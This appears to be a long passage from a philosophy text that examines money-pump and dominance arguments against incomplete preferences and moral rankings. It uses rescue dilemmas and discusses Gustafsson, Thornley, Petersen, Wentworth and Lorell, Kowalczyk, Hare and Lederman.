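Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) makes the fullest case against gaps, arguing that rational preferences must be complete. The book is about what a rational agent may prefer, not whom she should save, but its argument applies to rescues if we read "irrational" as "wrong". The simple pump above is a poor way to exploit anyone, because a trader who offered those exchanges might only end up swapping B for A. Gustafsson instead wants a pump that compels an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knows every offer in advance.

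He builds it in two stages. The first is meant to show that the rescuer should never leave A for B if A− will be available later. It has four premises:

1. Past choices do not matter. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
2. It is irrational to leave A and then settle for A−, if one knew from the start what the choices would be.
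3. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the series is irrational.
4. Whether a choice is irrational does not depend on what the agent actually does later, though it may depend on what she expects to do.

Suppose the rescuer leaves A for B and then goes back for A−. By premises 2 and 3, one of the two switches was irrational. The second was rational, because by premise 1 only B and A− mattered at that point, and neither is better than the other. So the first was irrational. By premise 4, it would have been just as irrational if she had stayed with B. She should therefore have carried on to A, as a precaution.

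In the second stage, this precaution leads the rescuer into a trap. Let A−− be a still rougher rescue of the one person, and B− a slightly worse rescue of the 100. Every version of A is unranked against every version of B. She gets up to three offers, and if she declines them all, she chooses between A and B−.

| Point | If she accepts | What declining could lead to | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
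| First offer | A− | A−− or B | Accept |
| Second offer | A−− | B | Either |
| Third offer | B | A or B− | Accept |
| Final choice | – | – | Choose either A or B− |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At the final choice she might take either option. So if she declines the third offer, she might end up with B−, which is worse than B, and she can get nothing better than B. She therefore accepts B. This makes the second offer in effect a choice between A−− and B, and she might take either. If she declines the first offer, she might end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, and she can get nothing better than A−, so she accepts A−. Yet she could have had A by declining all three offers and then choosing it.

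This stage needs four further premises. A gap must absorb small worsenings on both sides. The agent must reason backwards from later choices, at least at points she can reach without having acted irrationally. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. And if a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, however unlikely, those preferences must be irrational in every situation. Gustafsson adds that the series can be extended so that the agent pays a very large sum at the start, provided the gaps survive small differences in money.

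### The premise that past choices do not matter

Gustafsson defends premise 1 by comparing a lost option to a sunk cost. By the time the rescuer is with the 100 injured people, A is no longer available, and nothing she does will give the other person his hours back. She can choose only between B and A−. If she later regrets how things turned out, she should regret leaving A, because that was when she gave up something better than what she ended up with.

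This explains well where the mistake lies when she goes back, but it is harder to accept that she has also made one if she stays. Suppose she is justifiably certain that she will help the injured people once she reaches them. She is allowed to choose B in a single choice among A, B and A−, because nothing beats it, but she is not allowed to choose it in Gustafsson's series, just because she will pass a worse option on the way. In the second stage, she inflicts a rough rescue on someone for fear of a rougher one that she is free to refuse.

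Gustafsson expects this reaction and replies that his premises contain nothing about what the agent believes about her future choices, so they should be just as plausible when she is certain about them. But a defender of gaps can reply that if a reliable person may leave A for B, at least one of the premises is false.

The defender could reject premise 3. Gustafsson discusses a counterexample by Rabinowicz in which an agent is undecided between two orderings. One ranks B first, then A, then A−, and the other ranks A first, then A−, then B. The first ordering supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−, but neither supports both swaps. A rescuer in the cut-off model is in the same position. Gustafsson replies that if the series is irrational but no choice in it is, then nothing ever steers the agent away from completing it. The defender can say that the irrationality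 of the series gives the agent a reason to stop, because when she considers the second swap, she can see that it would complete the series. But then the second swap is the mistake, and premise 1 is false.

One could also reject premise 4. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson himself held that leaving A is irrational only if the agent goes on to choose A−. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future. If a rescuer turns round and is then killed by a falling tree, it does seem odd for the rightness of turning round to depend on what she would have done an hour later.

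So the defender does best to attack premise 1.

### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* criticises the use of money pumps to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. It points out that these arguments depend on substantive assumptions, which may be false. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The rescuer who left A for B has turned down A, so she stays with B rather than switch to A−, which is worse than A.

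The rule violates premise 1 because it forbids A− on account of an option that is no longer available. In the earlier pump against cycles, such a rule would have forbidden the rescuer to save a life when ARC required her to save it. When the ranking is incomplete but transitive, the rule never requires her to choose the worse of two options. If it forbids Y because she turned down something better, it also forbids anything worse than Y, since by transitivity that is also worse than what she turned down.

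The rule also always leaves her a permissible option, as long as she can keep what she has. Her current option was not worse than any alternative she turned down when she chose it, and the rule ensured that it was not worse than anything she had turned down before. She can therefore decline every later offer. If what she has can disappear, the rule needs an exception. For example, if someone else rescues the injured people while she is on her way to them, and she can now save only the person she left behind, the rule as stated would forbid her to save that person.

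The rule works badly if the ranking is acyclic but not transitive. Suppose the ranking puts B above A and A above C (curing a million headaches), but leaves B and C unranked relative to each other. A rescuer who has B may switch to C. If she is then offered A, the rule forbids her to take it, because A is worse than B, which she turned down. She must keep curing headaches while someone dies, even though she ranks A above C. To avoid this, she has to know the whole series of choices in advance and avoid C from the start.

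### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the same idea into a rule for choosing whole plans and proves several results about it. The rule starts from Strong Maximality, which *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposed for agents whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. An agent applying Strong Maximality eliminates every option that is worse than some other, then eliminates any remaining option that is exactly as good as one already eliminated, and continues until no more can be eliminated. If the ranking is transitive, the second step eliminates nothing, so the remaining options are the maximal ones.

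A plan specifies what to do at every point of choice the agent might reach. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts:

- Consider the plans still available, and keep those that survive Strong Maximality.
- Among these, choose any plan that was not worse than another plan at an earlier point.

The second part only decides between plans that the first part already allows, so the agent never acts against her current preferences.

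One of Gustafsson's trees shows how the rule works. The rescuer comes to a fork. The north road leads to a choice between A and B−, and the south road to a choice between B and A−. If past choices do not matter, she may end up with B− on the north road or A− on the south road, although A and B were both available when she started. Caution does not help, because both roads carry the same risk.

| Where she is | Outcomes still available | Not worse than anything still available | Allowed by Petersen's rule |
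|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | A, A−, B, B− | A, B | Plans that lead to A or B |
| North road | A, B− | A, B− | A |
| South road | B, A− | B, A− | B |

She may take either road. On the north road, A and B− are unranked, but B− was worse than B at the fork, so she saves the one person. On the south road, A− was worse than A, so she helps the 100. The rule also works for Gustafsson's three offers. From the start, it leaves only plans that lead to A or B, so she declines the first two. She may then accept or decline B, and if she declines, she chooses A over B−.

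Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no series of choices can compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts one, even through choices that are permitted but not required. A rescuer who may go from A to B to A−, but doesn't have to, is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Petersen proves that even an agent with no foresight is unexploitable if it follows Strong Maximality, there is no uncertainty, and the ranking satisfies Suzumura's condition on loops. Whether an agent is opportunistic depends on how it thinks about the future.

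| How the agent chooses | Is Petersen's rule enough to avoid every sure loss? |
|---|---|
| Picks the best plan at each point without predicting whether she will keep to it | Yes under certainty. Under uncertainty, yes if the chance of an event does not depend on what she plans to do after it |
| Works backwards from predictions of her own later choices | Yes, with or without uncertainty |
| Picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | Yes, since she never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start |

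Strong Maximality alone is not enough for the agent who works backwards, because an option can survive a comparison at one point in the tree even though it is worse than something that was available elsewhere. The second part of Petersen's rule is meant to exclude such options.

Gustafsson could accept these mathematical results, but he would object to the rule. He considers a similar proposal, on which an agent must keep to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it, and agrees that it would block his argument for completeness. But he thinks it isn't irrational to depart from the plan. At the final choice in his pump, the only thing wrong with B− was that B was better, and B is no longer available.

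If the pump is supposed to show that gaps lead a competent agent into pointless losses, Petersen has refuted it, because an agent who follows the rule avoids such losses and never takes an option she thinks worse than an available alternative. She may still be able to break the rule on some occasion without being irrational. But that counts against gaps only if Gustafsson is right that a rational agent must act as though she might break the rule, even when she knows she will not.

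### Keeping what one has

Another rule, which the economist Michael Mandler calls *status quo maintenance*, needs no record of past options. It lets an agent exchange what she has only for something strictly better. The rescuer who set out for A therefore keeps going when she hears about B, so she never makes the first switch that the money pump requires.

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, uses the rule to answer Temkin's argument that "better than" can be cyclic. He imagines a subject who is offered exchanges along a twelve-item version of Temkin's series from torture to a mosquito bite. The subject accepts most of the exchanges but refuses two, including one between flu and a longer migraine. He keeps whichever of those two ailments he has, even when the experimenters offer a small bonus for switching. When offered the whole list, he hesitates between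 two items and picks one arbitrarily.

Handfield argues that we can explain the subject's strange-looking behaviour by supposing that the subject has a transitive ranking with two gaps, and keeps what he has when he faces a gap. Someone with Temkin's cycle instead finds every item worse than some other, and if she therefore chose at random, she might choose the torture. Handfield claims only that his explanation departs less from ordinary views than Temkin's does, not that he has proved his subject rational.

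Status quo maintenance protects an agent even if she foresees none of the offers. If her ranking is transitive, her final option is at least as good as everything she held before. It is also not worse than anything she turned down, because any option better than her final one would also have been better than what she held when it was offered, so she would have accepted it.

However, the rule can make her miss an improvement. Suppose one of the 100 injured people is a doctor who could give her a drug for the dying person. If she goes to the injured people first and then returns with the drug, she can save the dying person and spare him months of illness (A+). A+ is better than A, but she can reach it only through B. If she judges each switch by itself, she refuses to leave A. The three rules therefore lead to different choices in this case.

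| Rule | On the way to A, may she switch to B? | After switching, may she take A−? | If B is the only way to A+, and she knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse what is worse than an option turned down | Yes | No | May stay with A |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Yes | No | Must leave A, and may then choose B or A+ |
| Status quo maintenance | No | – | Stays with A |

Handfield acknowledges part of this limitation when he says that status quo maintenance gives an agent with only local information *some* of the benefits of planning. Status quo maintenance also gives no guidance to a rescuer who has not yet set out for anyone.

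### Wentworth and Lorell on contracts

A different argument against gaps is based on the missed improvement. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to make them complete. Four years earlier, Wentworth had argued that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative by the agent's own standards. He says that Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, convinced him to change his view.

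They model an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In their example, John and David are choosing a pizza together, and they switch toppings only if both prefer the new one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they do not rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that each give up his veto in exchange for the other doing the same. The pair will then sometimes switch from mushroom to anchovy and sometimes from anchovy to pepperoni, so on balance they have less mushroom and more pepperoni.

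Invented figures show the gain. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. They then get one offer, anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy.

| Policy | Result | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both switches | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | All anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |
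| Accept both switches | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

Accepting both switches is better for each of them than refusing both. If the offers are unbalanced, David and John can randomise. Suppose the anchovy offer comes only half the time when they have mushroom. If they always accepted both offers, David's average would stay at 2. If they instead toss a coin at the start to decide whether David gives up his veto, his average rises to 2.25 and John's to 1.75.

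Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. Every gap that is insensitive to sweetening has this pattern. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, and that an agent will keep making contracts or commitments until its ranking is complete. They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. In their argument, the committee members ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. The value of holding a topping may change as time runs out or news arrives. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both would sign.

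The defender of gaps can reply, more basically, that the agent loses out because of its choice rule. In the pizza example, the agent follows status quo maintenance, which means it accepts a switch only if it prefers the new option. Mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni correspond to A, B and A+, and the agent will not switch from mushroom to anchovy on the way to pepperoni. Thornley's rule allows that switch. Petersen's rule goes further by comparing whole policies and eliminating the one that refuses both switches. The other three policies in the table remain, and none is better than another for both David and John. The agent can therefore avoid the dominated policy without deciding how anchovy compares with the other toppings.

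Similarly, a rescuer who expects several emergencies need not fix an exchange rate between deaths and injuries. In the earlier pair of emergencies, she can save either one life or 150 people from injury, and then either one life or 100 people from injury. She can rule out saving the life first and the 100 people second, because the opposite choices also save one life and prevent 50 more injuries. She may still save both lives or prevent all 250 injuries.

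### Whether past choices settle the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell can answer that each remaining policy looks like the behaviour of an agent with complete preferences. David by himself would accept only anchovy, John by himself would accept only pepperoni, and an agent that ranked pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom would accept both. An agent that avoids pointless losses may therefore end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

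Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent may do, what it must do and what it actually does. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that does not mean it preferred the hay all along, since it could just as well have gone for the water. Similarly, an agent that carries out one of several permitted plans could permissibly have chosen another when it started.

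In a comment on the post, Wentworth objects that this only "frontloads all the trammelling". The agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. If we need the gaps for their effect on the agent's later behaviour, it doesn't help that the agent could have picked another plan. Petersen answers that what was permissible at the start matters because it shows which options the agent has no preference between. Both are right, since a gap in the ranking survives the choice of a plan even though an observer who arrives later may see no sign of it.

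The worry is more serious when the agent does not know what choices lie ahead, because it cannot plan for all of them in advance. Petersen shows that if unexpected choices offer only outcomes the agent already knew about, its freedom among the originally acceptable outcomes does not shrink. New outcomes, however, can restrict it. Take the earlier example in which one death is unranked against any number of serious injuries from 50 to 200. Suppose the rescuer is on her way to the dying person, hears that she could help 190 injured people instead, and carries on. Then a road closes, and she can reach only 150 of them. By Thornley's rule she may no longer switch, because helping 150 is worse than helping 190. Of the 151 numbers in the original gap, only the 11 from 190 to 200 would still leave her free to switch.

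Petersen proves that such narrowing has limits. If preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent stays free to choose among options that are unranked against each other and not worse than any other option. A second result gives a minimum number of such options. If all the options are divided into classes so that two options are comparable if and only if they are in the same class, at least one option from each class stays open, however many choices the agent has faced.

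The second result does not help much with rescues, because it assumes that comparability is transitive. One death is clearly worse than one serious injury, so the two are comparable, and one serious injury is comparable to 100. But one death is not comparable to 100 serious injuries, so we cannot divide the options into such classes. The first result still applies. If the gap never ends, as in the cut-off model, then however many injured people the rescuer has passed over, a larger number would leave her free to switch. If the gap ends at 200, her past refusals can close nearly all of it.

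### Refusing someone because he was passed over before

An agent trading pizzas does no harm by letting its past refusals decide its later choices. In a rescue, though, someone may go without help because of what the rescuer did earlier. Suppose she left the dying person, has reached the 100 injured people, and learns that she can still go back. Thornley's and Petersen's rules require her to stay. A second rescuer who faces the same choice between the same people, but has not turned anyone down, may save the dying person. That person could fairly ask why the first rescuer's earlier decision to leave them should count against them.

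The rules can't be defended on the ground that going back would complete a series of switches that leaves someone worse off for nothing. The person left worse off is the dying man, who suffered from the delay. He has good reason to complain that she left, but no reason to complain that she came back. Under the rules, his complaint about the first switch becomes a reason to refuse him help at the second. This supports Gustafsson's view that the mistake, if there was one, was leaving.

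Larger numbers make the problem worse. Suppose the rescuer leaves 100 injured people to help the dying person, then learns that one of the 100 is now beyond help but that she could return and help the other 99. The rules forbid her to return, because helping 99 is worse than helping 100. Yet the 99 need her as much as they did before, and a newcomer would be free to help them. If she instead ignores the past, she may repeat the journey until only 11 are left.

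History can sometimes reasonably affect a choice. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers to decide by tossing a coin. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother rightly prefers to give her the treat, although she would have been just as happy for Benjamin to have it if he had won. Gustafsson argues that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving Benjamin the treat after Abigail has won would be a different and unfair outcome. The example therefore doesn't show that past possibilities matter in themselves.

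The same explanation covers some rescues. If the rescuer tossed a coin between the dying person and the injured people, and the injured people won, going back to him would deprive them of what they fairly won. If she promised to help them and they turned away other help, their claim on her is now stronger. In these cases she can justify refusing the dying person without holding it against him that he was passed over. She has no such justification if she turned round on a whim and told nobody.

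How morally acceptable the rules are also depends on what she knew. If she knew from the start that she would be able to go back, she should not have left the dying person unless she meant to stay with the injured. Petersen's rule is sensible here as a guide to choosing a plan, because a plan to leave him and come back is worse for him than a plan to go straight to him, and better for no one. If the chance to go back comes as a surprise, she had no such plan to reject. She may have been right to leave, and having left is a poor reason not to save him now. Going back gives her A− when she could have had A, but she did not foresee this when she left.

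The rules would be worse if a refusal in one emergency counted in another. Suppose the rescuer passed over a sick woman last year to help 100 injured people. Now the woman is ill again, and another 100 people are injured. A rule that treated "save this woman" as an option already turned down might require the rescuer to refuse her again, because her recovery would come a year later than if she had been saved the first time. Petersen's rule avoids this if it applies to complete plans. Helping the first 100 people last year and the woman this year is not worse than any other plan the rescuer had, so the rescuer may still save her.

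## Incomplete rankings under risk

So far the rescuer has usually known what each choice would achieve. If she is uncertain, cyclic verdicts can require her to choose something that is worse for everyone she could help. An incomplete ranking can avoid this, but only if there is an acceptable rule for comparing chances of outcomes that it does not rank against each other.

### Three islands in fog

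Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, imagines a captain whose ship carries medicine that three islands need. Without it, the only person on one island will die, 1,000 people on another will each lose an arm, and 1,000,000 people on the third will each lose a finger. Kowalczyk assumes the usual cycle of verdicts, in which the arms outweigh the death, the fingers outweigh the arms, and the death outweighs the fingers.

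The captain is between two of the islands but cannot tell which two because of fog. Each of the three possible positions has a probability of one third. The remaining island is always out of reach, and people on the farther of the two islands would have a stressful wait for rescue.

| Position | Closer island | Farther island | Verdict if she knew her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 death | 1,000 arms | Farther |
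| 2 | 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 fingers | Farther |
| 3 | 1,000,000 fingers | 1 death | Farther |

The wait is too minor to change any of these verdicts, so wherever she is, she should head for the farther island. According to *Statewise Dominance*, if she should choose one option over another whatever the facts turn out to be, she should also choose it before she knows them. So she should head for the farther island now.

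The islanders have reason to object if the rescuer heads for the farther island. Each has a one in three chance of rescue whichever way she heads, but if she heads for the closer island, nobody she saves has to wait. By the *Better-Prize Principle*, a given chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one, other things being equal, so heading for the closer island is better for every islander. By *Ex-Ante Pareto*, she should not choose an option if another available option gives everyone affected better prospects. She should therefore not head for the farther island.

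Kowalczyk points out that earlier puzzles about risk, including Horton's, assume that people will accept some risk. In his example, one of n shipwrecked passengers is on a desert island and would die of thirst without help, while the others are on a milder island and would get migraines. Nobody knows who is where. If a ship takes water to the desert island, everyone has a migraine and nobody dies. If it goes to the milder island, each passenger has a 1/n chance of dying and is otherwise fine. Going to the desert island is worse for everyone in advance only if the passengers would take a tiny risk of death to avoid a migraine. The three-islands puzzle doesn't need this assumption, because even the most cautious person would prefer a prompt rescue to a delayed one at the same odds.

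A defender of partial aggregation can respond with either of two versions of the view. On the *ex-ante* version, the captain works out each person's expected loss and then asks which of these losses are relevant. She heads for the closer island, because nobody can expect to lose anything by it. On the *ex-post* version, she works out the relevant harms for each position separately and then averages them, which favours the farther island. Heading for the closer island leaves 1,000 arms, a million fingers or one death, depending on her position, and all of these count. Heading for the farther one leaves the same harms, but the fingers no longer count, because the alternative is a death. The ex-post evaluations of the two islands differ only because of a one in three chance of a million lost fingers, which count in one position but not in another.

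Voorhoeve's published views suggest that he would favour the ex-post version. In 2013, he and Marc Fleurbaey argued against an ex-ante Pareto principle on the ground that one should decide as one would with full information. Kowalczyk takes no side, but he thinks giving up Ex-Ante Pareto means giving up the ideal of making choices that one can justify to each person.

### How gaps affect the puzzle

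Kowalczyk mentions incommensurability only in a footnote. He allows that people who believe in it may question the Better-Prize Principle, but sets this aside because incommensurability appears irrelevant to whether limited aggregation is true. However, the argument from Statewise Dominance depends on how the captain ranks the rescues, and that ranking may have gaps even though each islander has a complete ranking of their own outcomes, with prompt rescue above delayed rescue and delayed rescue above none.

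Suppose her ranking leaves neighbouring harms unranked, as the cut-off model did for lives, arms and fingers in Wu's case. Then she must head for the farther island only in position 3, where one death is weighed against a million fingers. In positions 1 and 2 she may go either way. Statewise Dominance applies only if she should choose the farther island in every position, so it no longer requires her to head there.

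No transitive ranking can require the farther island in all three positions. If it did, a delayed rescue of the dying person would rank above a prompt rescue of the fingers, which would rank above a delayed rescue of the fingers. That would rank above a prompt rescue of the arms, which would rank above a delayed rescue of the arms, which would rank above a prompt rescue of the dying person. By transitivity, rescuing him late would be better than rescuing him promptly. Kowalczyk's puzzle is therefore a problem for the cycle. His footnote is correct about the view he attacks, which includes all three verdicts, but his argument does not apply to a defender who replaces two of them with gaps.

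She still needs a reason to head for the closer island. Under one rule, an option is better than another if its expected total is better on every admissible ordering. Both options have a one in three chance of saving the life, the same chance of saving the arms, and the same chance of saving the fingers. They differ only in the stress of waiting, which counts against the farther island on every ordering, so the closer island is better.

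The result is the same for a version of the puzzle with four harms, based on the earlier ranking in which only lost fingers are unranked against the others. If four islands follow one another around the cycle, the captain has to choose the farther one in two of the four positions, but in the fog she should still head for the closer one.

In the original puzzle, this means that one time in three she saves fingers while someone dies. If the fog lifts in time, she must turn round. If it doesn't, the dying person can't object that heading for the farther island would have given him a better chance, because his chance was one in three either way.

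The conflict returns if we replace Statewise Dominance with a stronger principle, on which an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. The farther island is unranked against the closer one in positions 1 and 2 and better in position 3, so it is better under this principle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call the principle Strict Statewise Maximality and show that it produces cycles when the ranking has gaps. Let A again be a prompt rescue of the dying person, A− a delayed rescue of that person, and B a rescue of the 100 injured people, which is unranked against both. Three plans have the following results in three equally likely states.

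| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A | B | A− |
| Plan 2 | A− | A | B |
| Plan 3 | B | A− | A |

Plan 1 beats Plan 2 in state 1 and is unranked against it in the other two states, so Plan 1 is better according to the principle. By the same reasoning, Plan 2 is better than Plan 3, and Plan 3 is better than Plan 1. These rankings form a cycle, even though all three plans have the same chances of the same results. Someone who accepted gaps in the ranking to avoid cycles should therefore reject this principle.

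### Whether to take the sugar

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) raised the problem of *opaque sweetening* for incomplete rankings. The problem needs only two states. In a rescue version, let B− be a delayed rescue of the 100 injured people, and suppose that no rescue of the dying person is ranked against any rescue of the injured. A coin toss will determine the result of each plan.

| | Heads | Tails |
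|---|---|---|
| Delayed plan | A− | B− |
| Prompt plan | B | A |

One answer is that the rescuer must choose the prompt plan, which gives her the same chances of the same rescues without the delay. If we swap its results, so that heads leads to A and tails to B, the new plan is better than the delayed plan whether the coin lands heads or tails. Since the swap doesn't change any chances, it should make no difference. The general principle is *Stochastic Dominance*: a gamble is better than another if it has the same chances of better outcomes.

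The opposite answer is that she may choose either plan. However the coin lands, the prompt plan's result will be unranked against the delayed plan's. If she knew how it had landed, she would have no preference, so it is hard to see why she must have one now. Francis and Gustafsson call the principle behind this answer *Statewise Maximality*. It allows an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if the first gamble's outcome is not better in any state. In the three-islands puzzle, it would allow the captain to head for the farther island.

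Francis and Gustafsson argue that we cannot always defer to our better-informed selves in this way. Someone deciding whether to bet on a coin knows that, with full information, she would rank one of the two bets above not betting, but it can still be rational not to bet. They also point out that gaps in a ranking arise when the considerations on each side fail to settle a choice, and that those considerations still count when we compare gambles. In the rescue case, the dying person's chance is the same under each plan, and so is the injured people's, so only the delay distinguishes the plans.

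Their main argument shows that it makes no difference which side of the coin leads to A and which to B. Suppose the rescuer will either save the dying person or help nobody. Saving him is plainly better, so the ranking has no gap here, and it should not matter which of two equally likely states leads to which result. The same is true if the rescuer will either help the injured or help nobody. They then take three equally likely states and swap two results at a time.

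| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | Nobody |
| Swap A with nobody | Nobody | B | A |
| Swap B with nobody | B | Nobody | A |
| Swap A with nobody | B | A | Nobody |

None of the swaps makes the plan better or worse, so by transitivity the last plan is exactly as good as the first. Both plans have the same result in state 3, so we can ignore that state under the *Sure-Thing Principle*, on which states where two gambles have the same result don't affect how they compare. In the other states, the plans differ only in that A and B have changed places, so this change makes the plan neither better nor worse. The rescuer should therefore be indifferent to the swap in Hare's case, and should choose the prompt plan.

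A critic could reject indifference to the first swap as assuming the conclusion, but she would then have to care which state leads to which result even when she can rank all the results. That is a lot to accept in order to permit choosing the delayed plan. *Hard Choices Made Harder* (Doody 2021) builds on Hare's case to argue more broadly that no decision theory for such choices can satisfy every plausible constraint.

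### Negative Dominance and Independence

Taking the sugar does not settle every choice between gambles with unranked outcomes. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines Mira, who collects both. She would like more of either, but she does not rank keeping what she has against gaining four of one and losing two of the other. In the Hard Game, a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and if it lands tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, yet she prefers neither result to what she has.

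Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) states two principles that conflict in this game. The notation f ≻ g means that gamble f is better than gamble g.

- *Negative Dominance*: a gamble is better than another only if one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. In symbols, if f ≻ g, then o ≻ o′ for some possible outcome o of f and some possible outcome o′ of g.
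- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare. In symbols, for any h and any probability α above 0 and below 1, f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h.

The expression αf + (1 − α)h stands for a gamble that leads to f with probability α and to h otherwise. Negative Dominance implies that Mira should not prefer the Hard Game. To show that Independence implies the opposite, Lederman assumes that she values each good linearly and is neutral about risk. So when only one good is at stake, she is indifferent between a gamble and its average result. In the steps below, (4, −2) means gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

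1. Mira is indifferent between (0, 0), which is what she has, and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0). She is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By Independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and an equal chance of all four results.
3. Now improve two of them, by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She should prefer the improved gamble to (0, 0).
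4. The improved gamble contains an even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4), which she values as much as (−2, 4). It also contains an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4), which she values as much as (4, −2).
5. By Independence, the improved gamble is exactly as good for her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. She should therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

Lederman shows that the conflict does not depend on these exact numbers or on Mira's neutrality about risk. It also arises for claims about what is *better* for someone, for example if achievement and happiness replace matchsticks and marbles.

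Hare's case is different because it depends on which state leads to which result. Negative Dominance compares every possible outcome of one gamble with every possible outcome of the other. In the rescue version of Hare's case, A is better than A−, so the prompt plan can be better without violating Negative Dominance. One can therefore take the sugar and still refuse to rank the Hard Game above what Mira has.

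### Ways out of the conflict

Someone who keeps Independence can represent an incomplete ranking by a set of complete orderings and require them to agree about expected values, as in the reply to the three-islands puzzle. This rule is simple and general, but Lederman finds one of its consequences strange. If Mira can keep what she has or make either exchange, the rule permits all three options. But if she can only keep what she has or let a coin pick one of the exchanges, the rule requires her to toss the coin. This requirement is hard to explain, because she doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake.

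Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example about job offers. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values pay and holidays linearly may well prefer the first job because it is better on average in both respects, even if she doesn't prefer it to either outcome of the gamble. Her preference is reasonable but violates Negative Dominance.

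A vagueness theorist can keep Independence more easily. On every sharpening of "better", at least one result of the Hard Game is better than what Mira has, but which one depends on the sharpening. The game can therefore be definitely better even though neither result is definitely better. Negative Dominance still holds for "better" on each sharpening and fails only for "definitely better". This is an advantage of vagueness over genuine gaps, though Lederman points out that many reasons for accepting incomplete preferences are also reasons to think "better" itself is incomplete.

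The other main option is to keep Negative Dominance and weaken Independence. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever all its outcomes are ranked against one another. Mira should then accept an even chance of gaining four of each good or losing two of each, but she need not prefer the Hard Game, which has the same average. Nobody has a good explanation of why Independence should fail here. Defenders of risk aversion also reject Independence, but they usually think risk aversion is optional. On this theory, Independence fails even for someone who is risk-neutral.

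One could instead conclude that rational preferences, or betterness, must be complete. Lederman thinks the puzzle is some evidence for this, but not much. Which gambles are better may be a separate question from which outcomes are better. Similarly, doubts about how much a casino bet is worth don't make us doubt that ten dollars are worth more than nine.

### Chances for people

Unlike Mira's dimensions, which are things she collects, a rescuer's dimensions are people with claims on her. To see why this matters, suppose five people face death and 500 others face serious injury. On one plan, the rescuer draws lots to choose two of the five and 200 of the 500 to save. On another, she tosses a coin to decide whether to save all five or all 500.

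Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one death may permissibly count for as much as 50 injuries, 200 injuries, or any number in between, where all the injuries are serious. Saving all five lives is better than the lots plan only if a death counts for more than about 67 injuries, and preventing all 500 injuries is better only if it counts for less than 150. Both results are therefore unranked against the lots plan. By Negative Dominance, tossing the coin cannot be better than the lots plan. Yet it raises everyone's chance of rescue from 40 to 50 per cent. On average it also saves 2.5 lives and prevents 250 injuries, instead of two and 200, so it is better at every rate in the range.

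Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use this sort of conflict to argue against incompleteness. They combine Negative Dominance with a weak form of ex-ante Pareto, under which one gamble is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Given modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many forms of incompleteness.

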